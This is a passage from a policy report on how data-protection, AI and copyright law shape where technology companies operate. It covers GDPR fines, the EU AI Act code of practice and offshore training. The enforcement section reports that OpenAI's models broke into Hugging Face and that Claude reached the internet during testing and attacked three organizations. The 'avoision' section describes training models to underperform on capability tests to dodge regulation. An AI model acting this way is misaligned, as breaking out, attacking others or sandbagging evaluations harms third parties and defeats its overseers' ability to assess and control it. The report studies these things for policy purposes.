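| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
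| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

The commission replied that Irish law doesn't let it collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and that companies had appealed in most of these cases. Many of the appeals depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's highest court. The commission said it didn't consider any of the fines uncollectable. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Google decision brought total fines to about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half of one percent.

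The commission can also order a company to change its practices, which may matter more to a large company than a fine. Even these orders can take years to settle. In 2025 the commission fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China and ordered the transfers to stop, but The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the commission was reconsidering the ban. It acted much faster in August 2024, when it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train the AI model Grok. X agreed within days to stop using the posts in question. By February 2026 the commission had five large investigations of X under way, including one into Grok, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

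### OpenAI's move to Dublin

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no European establishment and therefore no lead authority. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority said that OpenAI hadn't properly informed people about the data it collected, had no legal basis for using so much of it in training, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data.

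Authorities in France, Spain and Germany were also looking into ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have faced different demands in each country. In September 2023 it announced a Dublin office, and on February 15, 2024, its Irish subsidiary became legally responsible for European users' data. Ireland's data protection commission became the lead authority for OpenAI's conduct from that date. Italy kept its case about OpenAI's earlier conduct and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal and that the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period.

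OpenAI's move to Dublin looks like a response to uncertainty. The GDPR was as strict there as in Rome, but OpenAI could deal with one authority instead of trying to predict the decisions of about 30. Biogen had a similar reason for preferring Cambridge to towns that had not yet decided on their rules. OpenAI may also have liked Ireland's record of slow decisions, and the timing fits that motive as well as it fits a wish for predictability. It had ordinary business reasons too, since most of its large competitors were already in Dublin.

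OpenAI did not move its research, and the same models served Europeans before and after the change. A company's choice of Ireland is also weak evidence of how careful it is. Anthropic, which ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index, and X, whose sister company xAI got an F, both use Irish subsidiaries for their European users.

### Facebook changes its users' contracts

Before the GDPR took effect, everyone who used Facebook outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. This was a tax arrangement, but Article 3 of the GDPR covers data that a European establishment handles, whether or not the data is about Europeans. A user in Brazil or India might therefore have been able to claim the law's protection.

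In April 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook would move its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms with its Irish subsidiary to terms with its American parent company. The change affected about 1.5 billion people, roughly four times as many as used Facebook in Europe. Facebook said that it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere and that it was making the change partly because European law required particular wording in its notices. But the users it moved could no longer rely on the GDPR or complain to the Irish regulator if Facebook broke that promise. LinkedIn made the same change.

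The transfer changed a legal address without moving any activity. Facebook's engineers and data centers stayed where they were, and the company kept all of its users. Uncertainty also had little to do with the transfer. Facebook could see that the GDPR would apply to anyone who had a contract with the Irish subsidiary, and it could calculate the maximum fine, 4% of its revenue. A vaguer law might have given it less reason to act. Because the same company was on both sides of the transfer, no business shifted from a careful competitor to a careless one.

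Facebook couldn't do this for its European users. The GDPR would have applied even if Facebook had given them American contracts too, because it offered them a service and monitored what they did. When Britain left the EU, Facebook and Google moved British users to American terms, but Britain had kept its own version of the GDPR, which still protected them.

### Clearview AI stays out of reach

Clearview AI, a small company in New York, has copied billions of photographs of people from websites and social media. Its customers, who are mostly American police and government agencies, upload a picture of a face and get back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Clearview didn't ask the people in the pictures. Five European authorities have fined it:

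| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from EU countries add up to about €96 million, and Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of them. The company has no office or customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unenforceable". The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, privacy campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put managers at risk if they travel to Europe.

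Clearview did contest the British fine. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled in its favor because its customers by then were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose work the judges considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, holding in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that British data protection law did reach the company. It didn't decide whether Clearview had to pay and sent that question back to the first tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) explains. In December 2025 Clearview received permission to take the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) described the appeal as still ahead in March 2026, so nearly four years after the fine it was still unsettled whether the British regulator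 had the power to impose it.

In the same period, larger companies held back from face recognition, and some blamed unclear rules, while Clearview, which had far less to lose, kept selling it. In June 2020 Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a national law, and Amazon stopped selling its own to them for a year to give Congress time to write one. In November 2021 Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, citing "ongoing uncertainty" while regulators worked on rules.

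This is close to what the selection claim predicts, and five regulators found that Clearview had broken the law, which is independent evidence that it was the less careful company. But the unclear rules that Microsoft and Amazon cited were American, and both companies were also responding to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Meta had recently agreed to pay $650 million for violating an Illinois law on face data, so a strict rule contributed to its decision. None of the three sold a searchable collection of strangers' photographs, so police who wanted one would probably have gone to Clearview anyway.

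### Smaller vendors lose ground on websites

The best data on what happened to thousands of small companies come from websites, which rely on outside vendors to place ads, count visitors and host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors appeared on more than 27,000 popular sites. They scanned each site up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

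A week after the GDPR took effect, the average website had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the cuts came within about two days of the deadline. Sites tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. As a result, market concentration rose by 17% on a standard index that adds up the squares of vendors' market shares. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%.

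Google and Facebook didn't gain websites, though. The share of sites using Google's advertising platform fell from 63% to 57%, but other vendors lost more.

The effect also faded. By December the average site had slightly more vendors than before the GDPR, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected websites to compare with, since even American sites might have European visitors, so they can't say what would have happened without the law. They consider the first week's results the most reliable, because other changes in the industry had little time to affect them.

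Uncertainty probably contributed, because websites didn't know how regulators would interpret the rules or whom they would punish, and no regulator fined anyone in this industry until December 2020. Sites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect the size of the fines explains this. A site that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe risks the same share of its worldwide revenue as one that earns all of it there, but has less to gain by taking that risk. This matches how exposure works in the theory. Sites with few European visitors also had the most reason to wonder whether they counted as targeting Europeans at all.

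But websites also dropped vendors, and concentration rose, when the rules became clearer. This happened when the advertising industry introduced a new system for recording users' consent in the fall of 2020, and again when the French regulator set a deadline for complying with its cookie rules in the spring of 2021. If uncertainty about the rules had been the main reason websites favored large vendors, more guidance and a credible threat of enforcement should have helped the small ones. It seems more likely that websites drop small vendors whenever they have to limit how many they use.

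### Fewer apps, for disputed reasons

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported much larger effects on phone apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the loss included apps that people wanted. The study used an economic model to estimate that consumers would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run.

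The claim about disappearing apps has a serious problem, which Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns pointed out in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022). Google had started removing outdated apps, clones and apps without a required privacy policy from its store at the time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although its developers had to obey the same law. Europe also supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the dates didn't fit, but Kollnig and Binns say they missed this cleanup.

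The objection is convincing for apps that left, because it explains the difference between the two stores, but it is weaker for new apps. Google's stricter reviews may have kept some out, but many developers also said the GDPR had deterred them. In the study's October 2019 survey of 650 app developers in Germany, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

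The survey also asked what made the GDPR hard to comply with, which helps to separate cost from uncertainty:

- 85% of the developers named administrative burdens.
- 48% named additional costs.
- 36% said they didn't know enough about the details of the law.

Even the last answer differs somewhat from regulatory uncertainty, since a developer may not know a rule that any lawyer could explain. But one developer wrote about removing several small apps because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Others described paying for legal advice and data protection officers. For a small developer, uncertainty and expense are hard to separate, because advice about an unclear law costs money. A large company pays for that advice once and spreads the cost over millions of users.

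Robin Berjon, a technologist who advises on European digital policy, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Supramundane Agency, 2026) that unpredictable markets go to "the incumbents who can absorb uncertainty as a cost of doing business". This is an opinion, but the website data fit it better than they fit the selection claim that unclear rules help companies with little to lose. Most website vendors had much less at stake than Google, but they lost share. Websites choose their vendors and face legal risk themselves, so they may prefer a vendor that looks able to handle a lawsuit.

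It is harder to tell whether the survivors were also more careful. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Among website vendors, the winners have a poor record. The French regulator fined Google €100 million in 2020 and another €150 million in 2022 for its handling of cookies, and fined Facebook €60 million. In 2018 neither company joined the industry's main system for passing along users' consent choices, which made compliance harder for websites that used their services. Regulators look harder at large companies, so a small vendor with no fines may just have escaped notice. Still, nothing in these records suggests that websites chose vendors for their care with data.

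### Attempts to clarify the law

The EU is now trying to make the GDPR simpler and faster. A regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027, normally gives authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with an extension for complex ones. If authorities meet the deadline, companies will gain less from the kind of delay that benefited Google.

The content of the law is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the people it described. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected that part when they agreed their position on October 21, 2026. They did support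 clearer legal grounds for training AI on personal data, along with safeguards for sensitive information such as health records. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and noyb, which campaigns for stricter privacy enforcement, counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments in *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026).

These proposals would change both how strict and how clear the law is. A rule that plainly allows developers to train on Europeans' posts, for example, would remove a restriction as well as legal uncertainty. If AI companies do more in Europe afterwards, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

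### The limits of a rule tied to users

The GDPR left companies little to gain by moving away, because it applies to companies that serve people in Europe wherever those companies are based. OpenAI could have stayed out of Europe, but it wanted European customers, so it set up a subsidiary there and accepted oversight by a European regulator. Facebook could move users in countries such as Brazil out of the law's reach, but not its users in the EU. Offshore crypto exchanges had more freedom to avoid American regulation, because they could serve the rest of the world without an American license.

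European regulators have less power over a company that doesn't need European revenue. They can keep Clearview from selling to European police, and Sweden fined its own police in 2021 for using the service. But they have not been able to stop the company from collecting photos of Europeans' faces for sale elsewhere. American law had more effect, because Clearview's money and customers are in the United States. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under the Illinois face-data law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave the people who had sued a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million.

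The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which received an F in the 2026 safety index, gave Italy an answer much like Clearview's. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. OpenAI had received a similar order two years before and had changed its service in response. DeepSeek lost some access to a market where it earned little, but Italians could still download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers without sending the company any data.

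## The EU AI Act: models withheld from Europe and companies that refused the code

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Like the GDPR, it governs access to the European market, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but they mostly cited privacy or competition law. Developers also split over whether to sign a voluntary code of practice, and their existing attitudes to safety and regulation explain that split better than regulatory uncertainty does.

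### What the Act requires

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required anyone who brings a new one to the EU market to document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

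The Act adds duties for the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

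The Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Paris must follow the same rules as one that trained it in Paris, although it is unclear how far the copyright duty reaches. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Developers can't choose a national regulator either, the way technology companies did by settling in Ireland, because the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the Office's authority to most products that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group.

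### Late guidance and moving deadlines

The Act left many details to later documents, some of which came late. A code of practice explaining how developers could comply was due by May 2, 2025, but came out on July 10. Guidelines on which companies and models the rules covered followed on July 18. The duties began on August 2, so developers had 23 days to study the final code. But nearly 1,000 participants had been involved in drafting it, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Large developers therefore probably had a good idea of what was coming.

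Developers also faced little immediate risk, because the Commission couldn't fine them for another year, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe five days after the duties began, so it evidently wasn't waiting for clearer rules.

The Commission's procedures were also slightly late. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but its rules for evaluating models and running cases that could end in a fine took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

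A different part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that these systems complied, but the standards weren't ready. According to the trade group Leaseurope, the July 2026 amendment therefore moved the start date for these rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI inside other products. The amendment took effect six days before the original start date. In the amendment's preamble, the EU admits that delays in preparing standards and national authorities had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

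The postponement gave at least 16 more months to companies that had done nothing to prepare, while companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 got little in return. This could favor careless companies, but the effect on frontier developers was small because, as the law firm Steptoe points out, the amendment didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

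The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected developers to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so it saw the requests directly.

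The Commission also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

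As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could open one that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. In September, another spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, and that developers should "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

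The Commission has few people to carry out such threats. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe puts the number working on AI safety at 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, safety groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check their claims about computing power and test results.

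It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts had questioned this in October. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a model's life begins with its main training run, which would bring testing before release within the rules. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the Act means.

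OpenAI and Anthropic are under scrutiny partly because they disclosed what their models had done. If the Commission fines them and gives them no credit for disclosure, other developers will have a reason to look less carefully for similar behavior in their own models. The Commission could reduce this problem by also treating a failure to look as a violation, but that would require a kind of checking that, according to the open letter, it can't yet do.

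### Products withheld from Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a version of its Llama model that could handle images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-reading versions, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction, which covered the entire family because all the models could read images.

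Meta's complaint was about the GDPR. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission had asked it to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta didn't know when it could resume. Axios reported that the AI Act wasn't the issue, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away.

Britain's privacy law was almost identical to the EU's, but Meta planned to release the multimodal model there and said it didn't see the same level of uncertainty. This is fairly good evidence that uncertainty alone can keep a model out of a market, though the British regulator may have been more lenient as well as more predictable. Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules, so it had a reason to make Europeans notice what they were missing. That September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an open letter titled "Europe needs regulatory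 certainty on AI".

In May 2025, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 4, the Irish commission allowed the company's training plan to go ahead with added safeguards, and a German court refused to block it.

Other products have been late for different reasons:

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
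| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | None in the launch announcement |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date | Competition law |

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open some features of its devices to rivals. This explanation is credible for the first delay, because Apple made Apple Intelligence available on Macs in the EU from the start. The same privacy and AI laws applied to Macs, but the EU had not designated the Mac's operating system under the competition law. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple attributed the second delay to regulators rejecting all its proposals. If so, Apple knew what the regulators wouldn't accept and objected mainly to how much they demanded.

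Privacy law seems to have had a wider effect on language models. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes research attributing slower launches to data protection rules. In all these cases, the companies changed where they offered a product, but none is known to have moved its research or training as a result.

Some delays have nothing to do with European law. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organizations because the model was good at hacking. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited about three months for access to the company's most powerful model. A list of products that reached Europe late would include this kind of delay, even though it came from the company's caution about the model.

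### Where European users went

The selection claim also requires that Europeans turned to less careful suppliers when products were unavailable. When Meta released Llama 3.2, Mistral and Alibaba had both just released open-weight models that could read images. Both companies rank below Meta in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but Alibaba's grade for current harms is higher than Meta's. A European developer who switched to Mistral therefore probably chose a less careful supplier, but this isn't clear for one who switched to Alibaba. The 2026 grades are only a rough guide to the companies' practices in 2024.

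There is no good evidence that many people switched because of the restriction. Alibaba's models gained on Llama worldwide, including in countries where Meta imposed no restriction, so they would probably have gained in Europe anyway.

During the other delays, Europeans had even less reason to turn to a careless developer, because the most obvious substitutes came from the best-ranked ones. While they waited for Claude, they could use ChatGPT and, after July 2023, Bard, whose makers rank second and third in the index. iPhone owners waiting for Apple's features can install apps from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

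### Who signed the code of practice

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to write down how they will assess and control risks, and to send the AI Office a report on each such model. They must all examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

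A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and "more legal certainty" in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The code is therefore a little like the clear rule in the worked example, which burdened developers but protected them from later punishment.

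Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies initially signed the code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all the chapters relevant to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that the code's copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach" and that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. These are objections to strict rules, and xAI accepted the chapter that deals most directly with danger.

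Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint contradicts the Commission's promise of more certainty, while the second is about strictness. The Trump administration also criticized the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it, so refusing had some political appeal.

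None of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai, appears on the Commission's list. They may see little to gain from signing, since they earn relatively little in Europe and already answer to regulators in China.

### Signing and safety

In the 2026 safety index, the four graded developers that signed the whole code average 1.82 out of 4.3, compared with 0.89 for the four that signed none of it. This is weak evidence that the more careful companies signed, because each group is small and signing counts toward the score. Mistral, which signed the whole code, has the lowest score of all, and xAI, which signed part of it, also failed.

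An older edition of the index avoids the circularity. The Future of Life Institute published it in December 2024, before the code was finished, and graded six companies:

| Developer | Grade in December 2024 | Later decision on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | D+ | Signed |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D | Did not sign |
| xAI | D- | Signed the safety chapter |
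| Meta | F | Refused |

The three companies with the best grades signed the whole code, and none of the other three did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that existing attitudes to safety and regulation strongly influenced the decision. Six companies is a small sample, and the index already gave weight to openness, which the code also requires.

Uncertainty explains the split less well. All the developers faced the same unclear law, but Google signed and Meta refused, even though both have large European businesses and long experience of GDPR fines. The timing also counts against uncertainty as the main cause. By September 2026 the Commission had issued guidelines, gained its powers and begun asking questions, but Meta was still not on the list of signatories and xAI had still signed only one chapter. Some important questions remain open, so Meta could say it is still waiting for clarity,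 but it is hard to explain why companies with similar exposure didn't wait too.

Meta's refusal to sign the code also didn't shift any activity to it. Meta has the same duties as Google, which signed, and may get more questions from the AI Office. It would gain an advantage only if it did less about safety and the Commission failed to notice. The same is true of a company that signs the code and then breaks its commitments.

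### Remaining ways around the Act

Companies can also try to reduce their duties while obeying the wording of the law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", because it falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They sort the possible methods into three groups:

- A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope. For example, it could run a model abroad and have a person there use the results to make decisions about Europeans, then argue that nobody used the model's output in the EU.
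- It can claim an exemption, such as the one for research or the one for open-source models.
- It can aim for a category with lighter duties. A developer might choose tests that make a model look less capable, or train the model to do badly on them.

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues say there was little documented avoision of the Act when they wrote, and they rely on examples from other industries. They also cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, which would matter to a start-up but is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. Large developers have more reason to avoid duties that could delay a launch or reveal secrets than to avoid this expense.

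The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is the clearest of these rules, but it already leaves out some capable models. Yew and colleagues point out that a developer could stay below it by using a large model to train a smaller one that performs almost as well. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for the R1 model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by the usual estimate, about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek probably used less computation because it had limited access to advanced chips. Still, a clear rule allowed DeepSeek, which later got an F for safety, to avoid the automatic presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold.

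The Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes for testing AI systems, which may create another gap. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that countries competing to attract companies could interpret the law differently, and that companies might then engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by choosing the country that suits them best. Companies may gain little from this, though, because, as Ahern notes, a sandbox can't relax the Act's rules, and completing one doesn't create a presumption that a product complies.

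Sandboxes are also meant mainly for high-risk systems, so they give frontier developers few chances to choose among regulators. The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office run its own sandbox for products that companies build on their own models, with priority for smaller companies. Those products would then be under the same authority that supervises the models.

The research exemption is a more serious gap for frontier AI. Yew and colleagues argue that it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and that work done under it can end up in products. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If lawyers who read the exemption broadly are right, the Act might not apply to a model that a company uses only to help build its next one. The AI Office's scientific advisers met on October 9, 2026, to discuss loss of control and AI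 systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's page about them.

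## Training models abroad: copyright and chip controls

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, so training elsewhere doesn't avoid it. Copyright law and American chip controls depend much more on where a developer copies its data and uses its chips. Chip controls have clearly pushed some Chinese companies to train abroad, because the rules are strict and chips are scarce at home. There is less evidence that copyright law has moved frontier training. No developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to escape an AI safety rule.

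### What can move and what can't

Training data and finished models are easy to send abroad. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short fragments of text. At about four bytes each, they come to around 60 terabytes, which would take less than six days to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. The finished model has 671 billion parameters and, at one byte each, would take an hour and a half. Video takes up more space, and a petabyte of it would take about three months to send.

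Chips are harder to move. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months, and larger runs need far more, along with buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. A developer can rent chips, but only where someone has already installed them. Developers can therefore go abroad for power and money even when regulation gives them no reason to leave. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a data center in Abu Dhabi designed to use one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The project needed American permission to export the chips.

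A developer can train a model abroad without moving its staff, because engineers can control a data center remotely. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible changes to copyright law, says the government knew of no frontier training in British data centers, although people in Britain help develop frontier models. Moving a training run abroad may therefore leave the same people making the same decisions about safety.

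Security gives a careful developer a reason to stay home. A model's weights are valuable, and a developer that rents chips abroad has to trust the data center's employees and the local government not to copy them. Investors can push a developer either to stay or to move. They may insist on a country whose courts they trust, or refuse to fund a company in a country their own government has restricted.

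The British assessment lists staff, hardware and energy as the main capital costs of training. It estimates the world market for training data at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024. That market is small partly because developers have taken so much data without paying for it. A country whose copyright law made them pay for all of it could become a much more expensive place to train.

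### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in London in January 2023 for copying millions of pictures from Getty's websites. Stability admitted that the training data included at least some of Getty's images but denied that anyone had copied them in the United Kingdom. That was a strong defense because copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally decides whether it is legal.

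Stability had staff in the United Kingdom during the training (Jones Day, 2025), but the training used a cluster of Amazon computers outside the country, according to the law firm William Fry. *A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Getty came to drop its claim. In late 2023 the judge let the claim go ahead but thought the evidence so far strongly supported Stability's account. When the two sides exchanged documents, Getty found little to contradict that account. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded the training data to British computers, and Getty dropped the claim.

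Getty could then only argue that Stable Diffusion was an illegal import. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work for business. On November 4, 2025, Mrs. Justice Joanna Smith ruled that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over watermarks that early versions of the model reproduced.

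The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question in December 2025. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the question novel and said reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. She also ordered the record to note that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing.

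The ruling gives the next developer a reason to train abroad. Stait and colleagues write that developers may now feel they can avoid infringing English copyright simply by making sure that the model doesn't store or reproduce data in the United Kingdom. Nothing in the case shows that Stability itself trained abroad to avoid British copyright law. It rented chips from Amazon that happened to be outside the country. If the Court of Appeal agrees with the judge, the law will be clearer and offshore training will be legally safer, so in this case clarity would encourage developers to train abroad.

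Stability still faces legal risk, though. Getty is also suing it in California, where a group of artists has a separate case set for trial in April 2027.

### Where copyright law allows training

Copying works so that a computer can analyze them is called text and data mining. Countries have very different rules about it, which the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares:

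| Place | What a commercial developer may copy without a license | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Very little | The mining exception covers only non-commercial research |
| European Union | Works it can lawfully access | Owners can opt out, for online works in a form that machines can read |
| Japan | Works it uses for analysis and not for anyone's enjoyment | It must not unreasonably harm owners, and official guidance excludes datasets sold for analysis and material behind technical barriers |
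| Singapore | Works it can lawfully access, even pirated copies if it didn't know they were pirated | The use must be for computational analysis |
| United States | Whatever a court considers "fair use" | Courts weigh four factors case by case |

Most frontier models are trained in the United States, where more than 70 copyright cases about AI have reportedly begun, rather than in Japan or Singapore, where the law most clearly permits training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites, yet it has stayed in the country despite the settlement and the remaining lawsuits. Developers seem willing to accept considerable legal uncertainty in a place with plenty of chips, power and money, especially when they have a reasonable chance of winning in court.

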